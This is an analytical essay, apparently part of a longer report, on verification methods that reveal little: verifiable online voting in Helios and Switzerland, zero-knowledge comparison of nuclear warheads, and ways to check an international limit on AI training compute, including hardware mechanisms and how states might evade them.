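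Defenders of verifiable voting reply that not everyone has to check. If a fraction f of votes has been altered, and k voters chosen at random check theirs and report any error, the chance that at least one altered vote comes to light is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of votes altered | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are almost the same for a town and a large country. About 313,000 Estonians voted online in the 2023 parliamentary election. If only 4% of them had checked their votes, that would have been more than 12,000 checks, and an attacker who altered one vote in a thousand would have had about a four in a million chance of going undetected.

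The calculation is correct if the checks are random and people notice and report errors. An attacker who knows that young men do most of the checking could alter the votes of elderly women. If only 6.6% of voters reported an error, as in the mock election, finding a 1% fraud would take about 4,500 checks instead of 299.

A complaint also proves little in Helios. If a challenged ballot contains a vote for Bob, the voter may say that she chose Alice, but she may have pressed the wrong button or be lying. Officials need to decide beforehand how many complaints would justify stopping an election. This is harder when the result is close, because a few altered votes can change it. Jones, Park and colleagues make the same point about random audits of paper ballots, which may turn into a full hand recount when the margin is very small, as in Georgia in 2020.

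One competent and honest expert is enough to expose a false proof of the count, as long as people listen. The Swiss case supports this claim. Three researchers at institutions in three countries, none of them employed by Swiss Post, found the flaw within weeks of the code's publication, before anyone had used the new system in an election. They could do this only because the code was open to them. The case also counts against relying on certification, because the people responsible for the system had missed a flaw that made its central guarantee worthless.

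Switzerland now invites such attacks every year. In the 2026 test, outside hackers reported six vulnerabilities and earned 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). None was critical and one was high-risk, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). Baloglu, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) call the current system one of the most advanced in political use, but argue that it still needs machine-checked proofs and protection against a corrupt component in the setup phase. Their criticism is also a sign that the system receives real scrutiny.

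Voters then have to decide which experts to believe. CDT (2022), a digital-rights group in Washington, argues that a proper audit can increase acceptance of a result, but that a number of "sham reviews" since the 2020 presidential election seem to have been meant to damage confidence. Someone who can't follow the mathematics may find a sham review as impressive as a real one. Letting the losing side choose its own expert helps, because its supporters have less reason to suspect someone their own party hired.

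The reply therefore answers the fear of large-scale fraud well, provided that enough voters check and the code is public. It doesn't answer the German court, which asked who may judge an election as well as how likely fraud is. Companies and governments that check one another's AI systems can employ their own cryptographers, so the court's objection matters less between them, but it still applies when they ask the public to accept the result.

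### Answers to the four questions

Helios kept individual votes secret from the organisers, other voters and any group of trustees too small to decrypt them. In 2025, no one could learn the total either. The Swiss flaws threatened the accuracy of the count but did not reveal how anyone had voted.

The result disclosed the vote totals, as an election is meant to do. In a very small or unanimous electorate, the totals also reveal individual votes. Helios's public board can show who took part, which some voters might prefer to keep private.

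Voters had to trust that the trustees wouldn't collude or lose their keys, and guarding against one of these dangers tends to increase the other. Voters also had to trust their own devices to keep their votes secret, since a challenge can expose a browser that changes votes but not one that leaks them. Most voters relied on other people to check the proofs, and in 2019 the official checking software would have accepted a false proof.

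The elections would have taken place without the technology. The IACR voted on paper until 2008, and Estonians voted online for eight years before they could check anything. Verifiability probably helped Swiss online voting return in 2023, because federal rules require it. That return gave citizens abroad a way to vote when postal ballots arrive too late. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reported on 30 November that Graubünden, Lucerne, Neuchâtel, St Gallen and Thurgau planned to expand online voting despite the failure in Basel. Helios and similar systems offer much more oversight than unverifiable online voting, with little loss of secrecy. Their main advantage over a well-run paper count is convenience, but ordinary voters find the evidence harder to judge.

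## Comparing nuclear warheads without seeing their design

A Helios voter can check her ballot because she knows how she voted, but an arms inspector looking at a sealed container doesn't know what is inside. The owner says that it holds a nuclear warhead due for dismantling, but it might hold scrap metal while the warhead stays hidden elsewhere. Radiation measurements detailed enough to confirm that the warhead is inside would also reveal its shape and materials, which nuclear states don't want rivals to learn. Giving inspectors unrestricted access to a warhead would also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

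American and Russian negotiators have mostly avoided this problem by limiting deployed weapons, which inspectors can count by checking missile silos, submarines and bombers. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston expected that the next treaty might also cover short-range weapons and warheads in storage. Inspectors would then have to confirm that individual warheads are genuine.

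### A box that shows only pass or fail

The older method uses an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures an object's radiation, compares the result with an agreed standard, and shows only whether the object passed. The standard can be an attribute, such as a minimum plutonium purity, or a template, which is a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real.

Britain and Norway started building an information barrier in 2007. The device analyses gamma rays from a sample to estimate its ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, two forms of the element with different masses. Weapons contain mostly the lighter one. The device reports whether the ratio is above a threshold without revealing the ratio itself. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports a first field test of two prototypes in June 2009, at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. In autumn 2012 the team measured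 real plutonium, several hundred grams at a time, at Dounreay in Scotland. They then improved the analysis and tested it on standard samples in 2014.

Measuring plutonium proved easier than making a box that both sides could trust. According to Physics World, an inspector could use the box to steal secret data, and the weapon's owner could rig it to pass harmless objects as warheads. A few hidden lines of code might be enough for either. Once the box has measured a real warhead, the weapon's owner also has good reason not to let the inspector open the box and check it.

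The two countries tried to reduce these fears by designing the box together from standard commercial parts. They wrote its software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in a low-level one closer to the machine's own instructions, to find out which was easier to check. In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom still described the box as a research tool, and wrote that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction and guarding it afterwards was elaborate and time-consuming. The two are close allies who wanted the project to succeed, so rivals would probably find it harder.

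Even a trustworthy box would not have been enough. In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Norwegians played the inspectors, and the British hosts withheld the building plans and container designs for security reasons. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the hosts could fool a detector inside the building, and they never worked out a suitable way to inspect the building itself.

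### Counting to 5,000

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed never recording the secret. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in a paper of the same title, introduce the idea with a game. Peggy has two cups with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Victor without telling him the number. She secretly puts enough marbles in each of two buckets that adding either cup's marbles will bring the total to 100. Victor decides which cup goes into which bucket, then counts. If both buckets hold 100, he has good evidence that the cups matched but still doesn't know how many marbles were in them.

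For warheads, a generator fires neutrons through the object at an array of detectors. Some parts of the weapon block more neutrons than others, so the counts form a picture similar to an X-ray. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. The detectors have no electronics to tamper with, and the warhead's owner, the host, can put some bubbles in them before the measurement.

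Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should finish with 5,000 bubbles, about as many as it would record with nothing in the way. The host knows that a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 1,200 bubbles in one detector, so he secretly preloads that detector with 3,800. He preloads 3,000 in another detector, behind a part that lets through enough for 2,000. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to 5,000, so the inspector sees no picture of the warhead, only a uniform count she could have predicted.

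The total varies a little because neutrons arrive at random. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average, or about 71 here. If the host has substituted a material that lets through enough neutrons for 1,500 bubbles, the detector will show about 5,300, more than four standard deviations too many. A change that added only 30 bubbles would be too small to distinguish from random variation with one detector. But across 100 detectors, the same change would add about 3,000 bubbles, more than four times the standard deviation of their combined total, which is about 707.

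The preload must also have random noise. If the host counted out exactly 3,800 bubbles every time, the only randomness in the total would come from the 1,200 added during the inspection, and the standard deviation would be about 35 instead of 71. The inspector could then repeat the measurement and square the standard deviation to recover the secret 1,200. About 200 readings at one position would be enough to estimate it to within roughly 10%.

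The host can avoid this by preloading the detector with neutrons too, which produce 3,800 bubbles on average. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) then add up to 3,800 + 1,200 = 5,000. This total is the same for any secret count, so the spread no longer reveals anything about it.

### Why the inspector chooses the detectors

A dishonest host could prepare a special preload for a fake warhead. If the fake lets through enough neutrons to produce 1,500 bubbles, a preload of 3,500 would bring the total to 5,000. The inspector therefore also measures a reference warhead that she believes is real, and decides at the last moment which detectors to use on which object.

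| | Reference warhead (adds 1,200) | Fake (adds 1,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest preload (3,800) | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| False preload (3,500) | 4,700 | 5,000 |

The host avoids detection only if the inspector happens to put the honest preload behind the reference warhead and the false one behind the fake, which she does half the time. If each round uses new detectors and a new choice, his chance of passing five rounds is about 3%.

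Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate the host's chance of cheating undetected when ten objects are tested together. The host's best strategy is to present nine fakes alongside the reference, with nine false preloads and one honest one. The inspector has a one in ten chance of putting the honest preload behind the reference. If the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's chance of going undetected is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Further rounds would reduce that chance.

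Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk. An inspector who sees 4,700 and 5,300 learns something about how the real warhead differs from the fake. The protocol guarantees secrecy only if the host follows it, which gives him another reason to be honest.

### Cubes in a box

In 2016 Philippe and colleagues tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead, under a metal hood with seven detectors in a row behind it. They added up ten short exposures to get a target of 1,191 bubbles per detector. They then tested an identical pattern and four altered ones.

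| Object tested | Chance that a matching object would differ this much from the target |
|---|---|
| Identical pattern | 47% |
| Mirror image | less than one in a quadrillion |
| One steel cube added | less than one in a quadrillion |
| One steel cube removed | less than one in a quadrillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The last row shows why the two sides have to agree on a threshold beforehand. If they rejected anything with a chance below 5%, they would catch the aluminium cube, but they would also fail one genuine object in twenty. With a threshold of 1%, the altered pattern would pass. The team recommends stricter tests or more repetitions for differences this small.

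The noise in the experiment was slightly above the ideal level. Part of the excess came from the host's picture of the reference pattern, which the team had made from only ten exposures. Any error in that picture would recur in every preload made from it, so an inspector who tested many genuine objects might gradually learn something from the error. The host could make the error arbitrarily small by taking more exposures.

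The test used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. Its fast 14 MeV neutrons pass through objects well but are poor at distinguishing between isotopes. Glaser and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that such neutrons cause fission in uranium-235 and uranium-238 at similar rates. A fake made of the wrong uranium isotope might therefore be harder to detect than one made of the wrong metal. To address this, Glaser and Goldston simulated a second beam of slower neutrons, using a plutonium sphere with the wrong mix of isotopes as the fake.

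### A rival design

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposes a method that measures a warhead's shape and isotopes together. According to MIT News, the method uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which an atom's nucleus absorbs a photon. Each isotope absorbs photons of different energies, so replacing the plutonium with another material changes the signal. To hide the design, the host puts a foil of secret composition behind the warhead, and the detector records only the combined effect of the two. The team tested the method on a simulated Soviet warhead.

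Little published criticism addresses this design in particular. Three years later, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) wrote in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* that earlier proposals had not combined isotopic sensitivity with information security. This is a surprisingly broad judgement from a co-inventor of the Kemp design, and scientists promoting a new method naturally emphasise the faults of older ones. Engel and Danagoulian's method uses the neutron energies that particular isotopes absorb most strongly, and they showed in an experiment that it was feasible.

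### How the secret could still leak

The most thorough criticism of the bubble method came from American weapons laboratories. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes a day-long review at Sandia National Laboratories by specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control. The reviewers liked the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it might also be useful with other kinds of detector. They also noted that a detector reading 5,000 contains no secret, so the inspector could take it away and check that it worked, which she could not do with an information barrier.

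The panel's main worry was that an honest host could reveal his design by accident. If he placed the warhead slightly out of line with the detectors, each internal edge would appear as a strip of high counts next to a strip of low ones. If the neutron generator failed to start, the detectors would show only the preloads, and anyone could subtract them from 5,000 to get the warhead's full image. Smaller errors might stay within the noise in each inspection but add up over many. The inspector would also want to see the system reject a fake before relying on it, but the system leaks design information when it rejects an item.

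Marleau and colleagues suggested removing the detectors and mixing them up before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector would see whether any total was wrong but not where. Glaser and Goldston suggested a commitment, in which someone photographs the detectors without looking at them and leaves the film undeveloped. The host then checks the detectors in private. If he finds nothing revealing, he hands them over, and the inspector can compare them with the photographs to check that he hasn't changed anything. This protects a host whose equipment has failed, but if the host refuses to hand over the detectors, the inspector must decide how to interpret the refusal.

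Cryptographers can repeat a digital proof thousands of times with almost no effort, while each measurement of a warhead could take from tens of minutes to hours. The panel thought that more than a few dozen measurements per object would be impractical. It also noted that a verifier in a zero-knowledge proof can't use the record to convince anyone else. Cryptographers count this as an advantage, but two governments dismantling weapons may want to convince the rest of the world.

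### Is the reference warhead real?

The test can show only that the objects match, however many times the inspector repeats it. Marleau and colleagues point out that all the items a country declares could match because they are all equivalent to an empty container. The inspector needs at least one object she already knows is a warhead, and the protocol can't supply it. Auditors of AI training have a similar problem when a developer commits to data that may be incomplete.

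Glaser and colleagues would let the inspector pick the reference warhead at random from those deployed on missiles. A country could have put fakes on some missiles in anticipation, but the Sandia panel suggested that the inspector could pick several warheads and test whether they match. Suppose a country had fakes on half its missiles and the inspector picked five. The chance that all five were fakes, and so matched one another, would be about 3%. To have an even chance of fooling the inspector, the country would need fakes on about 87% of its missiles. That would leave real warheads on only about 13% of them, a deeper cut than most treaties would require.

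This argument seems strong for a warhead type that a country deploys in large numbers. It is weaker for old or short-range weapons kept in storage, because the inspector can't take a reference warhead of that type from a missile on alert. These weapons are among those a new treaty would need this technology to cover. The inspector must also keep the reference sealed and under watch from the moment she picks it, and have it available for every later comparison. The panel found no way to avoid this requirement and asked whether a protocol might someday compare warheads across time.

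The resonance methods also need a trusted reference. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, compare a warhead with a "previously authenticated template". None of these methods can find a warhead that a country hasn't declared.

### Slow progress towards a treaty

Princeton University (2016) listed questions that remained after the cube experiment, including how to confirm that the reference warhead was genuine, how the inspector could trust detectors that the host had preloaded, and whether it was safe to fire neutrons at real warheads.

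Later work has dealt with parts of this list. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020) describes a detector that scatters laser light in a pattern too complicated to copy. The inspector records its responses to many laser settings before she hands it over. Later she names a few of those settings at random, and if the responses have changed, she knows the host has altered or swapped the detector. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) still concluded that nobody had fully worked out the best protocol.

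By late 2026 there was no public record of anyone testing a zero-knowledge comparison on a real warhead, or of a treaty that used one. The politics had also become less favourable. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Answers to the four questions

The Princeton experiment protected only the arrangement of some metal cubes. In principle, the method would hide a warhead's shape and materials from the inspector, though the host's staff would need to know them in detail to prepare the preloads. The British and Norwegian box hid the exact isotope ratios of real plutonium, but never measured a weapon.

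A successful test would reveal only that the objects matched. A failed or badly aligned test could expose part of the design, so secrecy depends on both honesty and careful work.

Neither side would have to trust electronics that the other might have altered. The inspector would still have to trust the origin and custody of the reference warhead and the detectors' adherence to the predicted physics. The host would have to make sure that the inspector only counted bubbles in the agreed way and took no other readings from the detectors.

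No cooperation has yet depended on this technology, and some disarmament has gone ahead without it. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from its weapons stockpile into fuel for American power stations. The United States monitored the dilution, which didn't require seeing a warhead. That arrangement couldn't confirm that a particular weapon had been dismantled, but the zero-knowledge method might eventually make this possible.

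## A verified limit on AI computing between rival states

Suppose the United States and China agreed that no AI training run may use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about 26 times as many as the Llama run discussed earlier. Checking this limit would be harder than inspecting a warhead, which is a physical object that can be measured. Inspectors would have to find out what millions of chips in another country had been calculating, when the same chips are also used to answer customers' questions and run secret government programs. No such agreement exists, so the evidence comes from arms control theory and from proposals that nobody has yet carried out.

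### Enough transparency, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep arming when both sides would save money by agreeing to stop. One reason is that inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to defeat the inspected state in a war. Without that risk, a state could settle fears of cheating by letting inspectors in.

Let t be the chance that monitoring exposes a violation. To deter cheating, t has to reach a minimum, which is higher if the state could arm quickly or would gain a lot by arming. To keep the inspected state safe, t also has to stay below a maximum. Above it, the inspecting state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the agreement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

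minimum t ≤ maximum t.

Coe and Vaynman argue that states often can't meet this condition. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

States have had more success where they could check compliance from outside. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws lessons for AI from the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect for itself, and left underground tests legal. AI training is more like an underground test, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what the chips are doing.

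Privacy-enhancing technologies could raise the highest chance of detection that two rival states would accept. Suppose deterring cheating requires at least a 60% chance of detection, but any inspection with more than a 40% chance would expose too much, so the states cannot agree. If secure hardware and cryptographic proofs revealed only whether a state was complying, the maximum might rise to 70%, and the states could agree on a level between 60% and 70%.

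Privacy-enhancing technologies remove the trade-off only if the danger lies in what inspectors learn incidentally. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. A device that showed only whether a building contained banned weapons might have eased that fear. But between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed its military weakness. Even a perfect proof of how few weapons Britain had would have revealed that weakness.

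Coe and Vaynman also show that, in their model, the two states always reach an agreement if monitoring exposes nothing useful in war. This doesn't mean better cryptography would produce an AI treaty, because the model lets one state reward the other for complying by making concessions elsewhere. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual agreement.

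### What a true answer gives away

If China proved that its largest run had used less than 10²⁶ operations while American companies were openly approaching the limit, Washington would learn that China's largest run was less than a tenth the size of America's. It might decide it could safely demand more. An agreement that also required tests of dangerous abilities would reveal other weaknesses. A state that proved its best model couldn't find serious software flaws would also show its rival that it probably had no model that could help defend its own networks by finding such flaws.

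The number of chips a state owns is also hard to keep secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and lets the other side check it. The state then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an H100 in training, a run at the limit takes 694 million chip-hours.

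| Chips in the country | Chip-hours in a year | Share the state must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 876 million | 21% |
| 1 million | 8.8 billion | 92% |
| 10 million | 88 billion | 99.2% |

The state with the most chips therefore has to open its registers most fully. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the unexplained time was below 694 million hours without revealing the total. But the inspector also needs the total to check whether any chips are missing.

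### Seven yes-or-no answers

Several statements can together disclose a secret that none of them discloses alone. Suppose a rival knows that a run used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, and can ask for a zero-knowledge proof of whether the run exceeded any figure the rival names. The rival should pick the figure that halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. If the run actually used 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the answers are as follows.

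| Did the run exceed this many operations? | Answer | Remaining range (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 × 10²⁵ | No | 1.00 to 10.0 |
| 3.16 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 3.16 to 10.0 |
| 5.62 × 10²⁵ | No | 3.16 to 5.62 |
| 4.22 × 10²⁵ | No | 3.16 to 4.22 |
| 3.65 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 3.65 to 4.22 |
| 3.92 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 3.92 to 4.22 |
| 4.07 × 10²⁵ | No | 3.92 to 4.07 |

The original range spanned a factor of 100. After n answers, it spans a factor of 100^(1/2ⁿ), which is about 1.037 after seven answers. The rival then knows the size of the run to within about 4%, even though every proof was perfectly zero-knowledge.

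This could happen without any plan to spy. The two states might attach different duties to several thresholds, or lower the limit as algorithms improved, and each new limit would require another answer. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, after three years a run of 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ today.

### When silence becomes evidence

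When proofs are easy to produce, a state can also come under pressure to reveal more than an agreement requires. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in separate 1981 papers about sellers who can prove how good their products are but can't fake the proof. Buyers assume that a seller who stays silent has something to hide, so every seller whose product is better than the worst has a reason to prove its quality.

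Suppose four states have signed the limit, and each wants the others to believe its computing is far below the limit. Their largest runs used 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the permitted amount. Everyone knows these figures but not which state each belongs to. If all four stay silent, observers expect 50% from any of them, so the state at 20% gains by proving its figure. Observers then expect an average of 60% from the others, which gives the state at 40% a reason to prove its figure. Once it does, the expected average rises to 70%, and the state at 60% proves its figure as well. Everyone then knows the last state is at 80%, even though it has proved nothing.

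This unravelling stops if producing a proof takes more resources than the good impression is worth. Proofs of training still take far more computation than the training itself, so for now a state has an innocent reason to stay silent, which more efficient proofs would remove. Unravelling can also stop if observers aren't sure that the state can produce a proof, perhaps because its chips lack the necessary hardware.

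Between rivals, a more important condition for unravelling is that observers know which impression the state wants to make. A government may want its treaty partners to think its training runs are small and its military rivals to think they are large, so either a strong state or a weak one might stay silent. Unravelling therefore seems a greater danger for companies competing for one regulator's trust than for the United States and China, though a crisis in which both wanted to look harmless could change that.

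### How the limit would be checked

Baker and colleagues tried to design checks that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation. They consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so smaller users would be exempt. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state had described its declared computing accurately and that it had no other large-scale computing. The researchers propose six "layers" of verification, which they consider largely independent.

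| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record traces of each chip's work for confidential analysis | One state may not trust the other's chip supplier |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate how much work the chips did in total | Needs a separate trusted cluster for analysis |
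| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Fails if people lie well |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence through spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can't easily check the evidence |

The sensors are used together with partial repetition, in which physically secured chips rerun parts of the programs a state has declared to check whether they give the declared results. Inspectors then compare the declared work with the total the data centre could have done, as estimated from power meter readings. If the declared work falls well short of that total, the data centre's chips may have been doing undeclared work.

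The analysis would take place in a small cluster that both states helped to secure, and only the finding would leave it, so that the models, data and code stayed protected. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement and call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The network taps and sensors both seem to need such a cluster, so if one state secretly controlled it, two of the six layers might fail together.

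Scher and Thiergart favour another method that reveals very little because it restricts the chips instead of monitoring them. Inspectors would let small groups of chips, for example 128, communicate quickly with one another but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for the groups to train a large model together.

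A rough calculation shows why this might work. If a group of 128 chips produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it needs a connection of 0.4 megabytes a second. To train a model together, the groups have to exchange gradients, the adjustments that each calculates for the model's weights. For a model with 400 billion parameters, a full set of gradients takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending one set over that connection would take 23 days, and training needs many thousands of these exchanges. Inspectors would need access to the building and its cables but not to any code. However, the state could compress the gradients or exchange them less often, and Scher and Thiergart identify advances in such methods as one of the main difficulties.

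### Whose chips and whose cables

If the verification features are inside the chips, each state has to trust whoever designed and made them. China would have to believe that American chips didn't send its secrets to Washington, and the United States would have to believe that Chinese chips recorded their work accurately. The second problem is becoming the harder one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the NVIDIA chips it was allowed to buy and was building its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

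Baker and colleagues want engineers to scan a chip's physical layout and check it against the design files, but list the technique as an unsolved problem. Inspectors wouldn't have to scan every chip. If one chip in a hundred had a hidden change, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, by the same arithmetic that applies to voters' checks. The sample would have to come from the chips in use, because a manufacturer could make an unaltered batch for the inspectors.

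Separate devices would avoid some of these problems. The two states could design and vet a network tap together, then attach it to chips that neither fully trusted. Another proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip communicated with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. This would give a lot of power to a device that a rival helped to design. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action.

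Chips could also help prove their location. A chip would answer signed messages from servers around the world, and each server would time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that whatever signed it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The inspecting state would learn only the chip's approximate location. But if someone extracted the chip's signing key, a decoy could answer for it while the chip ran elsewhere. Teams with physical access have defeated the attestation of today's secure chips, so a government with its own laboratories probably could too.

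### What could work now

Baker and colleagues believe that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. They base this on interviews with 18 experts and on having found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but nobody has tested the system against a determined government. They expect that states could get round the hardware-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation.

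Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of their methods need years of research, though they think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They are still optimistic that states could verify many agreements soon, because inspectors could make up for the missing technology by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. This access might satisfy the inspectors, but it would bring back the exposure that the technology was supposed to prevent.

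Verification would expose less if each state kept its large-scale AI work in data centres separate from its other secret work. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are most dangerous where a state keeps other secrets in the same place as the weapons. They compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which would require visits to a few large plants, with a ban on making weapons from it, which could require searches of many military bases. A data centre that also analysed intelligence or simulated weapons would be like those bases, because even a carefully limited network tap would sit beside other secrets. Inspectors would have less to discover by accident in a data centre that a commercial company used only for AI.

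Separation would cost money, and a list of the most important AI sites would help anyone planning to attack or sabotage them. The list would also leave out military and intelligence sites, which are an obvious place to hide a forbidden run. Inspectors would still need some assurance that those sites didn't contain large numbers of AI chips.

### The data centre nobody declared

No proof about declared data centres can show that others don't exist. A state could honestly prove that every registered chip had complied while running a forbidden project on chips it never registered. Better cryptography won't help, because a cryptographic commitment covers only the data the state puts into it.

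Scher and Thiergart would look for missing chips rather than hidden buildings, because a state could spread its computing across many ordinary-looking sites. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could monitor the factories, record what they produce and follow each chip to its data centre.

Even a small gap between the records and the inspectors' count would matter. Suppose factory records showed that a country had received ten million chips, but inspectors could find only 98.5% of them. At the speed assumed earlier, the 150,000 missing chips could complete a run at the limit in 193 days. The state could divide them among 30 sites with 5,000 chips each. Breakdowns, smuggling and bad paperwork could easily produce such a gap even if the state had no forbidden project. Inspectors would also have to trace chips sold before the agreement, when nobody kept a complete register.

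Finding every chip would still not show who was using it. A state could rent computing power in a third country that hadn't signed the agreement. According to The Straits Times, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November 2026, including for overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power.

People may be the best source of evidence about a hidden project. If 500 people knew about it and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be over 99%. If the government chose people so loyal that each had only a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would fall to 39%. Satellite images, public records and espionage could add evidence, but none of them could rule out a well-hidden site.

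Iraq shows how hard it is to settle such doubts. The outside world learned about much of its hidden biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected following a family dispute. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American intelligence still concluded in 2002, with almost no direct evidence, that it was pursuing such weapons. Because Iraq had hidden its earlier work so well, the lack of evidence did little to show that it had stopped.

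### Limiting what the proofs disclose

The simplest way to prevent the threshold search is to allow only one question, whether a run exceeded the limit. If the states need more detail, they can fix several thresholds in advance. Seven thresholds spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale would divide the range from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ into eight bands, and the rival would learn the size of a run only to within a factor of about 1.8. But with coarse thresholds, a state just below the limit might look the same as one far below it, so other states would get little warning before it crossed the limit.

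Fixed reporting dates would stop a rival from asking for proofs when a new model or a political crisis made the answer especially revealing. They would also hide exactly when a state reached a threshold. But a million chips could complete a run at the limit in about 29 days, so a state that reported every six months could finish a forbidden run and use the model for months before its next report was due.

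The states could also exchange their answers simultaneously. Each would commit to its answer before seeing the other's, so neither could change its answer in response. But one state would still have to reveal its answer first, and the other could then refuse to reveal its own. If the two governments could agree on a trusted intermediary, it could hold both answers and release them together. Even then, a lagging state may lose more than the leader by revealing its position.

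Secure multiparty computation could instead give one joint answer, such as "everyone complied". With many participants, a negative answer would not show who had cheated. This protects the innocent as well as the guilty, but it makes enforcement nearly impossible. If only two states took part, an honest one would know immediately that the other had cheated.

An agreement could prevent unravelling by banning voluntary proofs beyond the required ones. The ban would protect a state that preferred to stay silent, but in a crisis it would also prevent an innocent state from reassuring the others with extra proofs.

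The states would also be disclosing some of their secrets to verify a limit that may not reflect how dangerous a model is. Baker and colleagues warn that confirming a run used fewer than a certain number of operations doesn't establish that the model is safe.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had not publicly made verification part of their talks. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these as voluntary confidence-building measures with no mechanism for enforcement or verification.

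In a November speech quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models". This could eventually help them agree on what a test should measure, but sharing methods is very different from letting a rival check the results.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according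 to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

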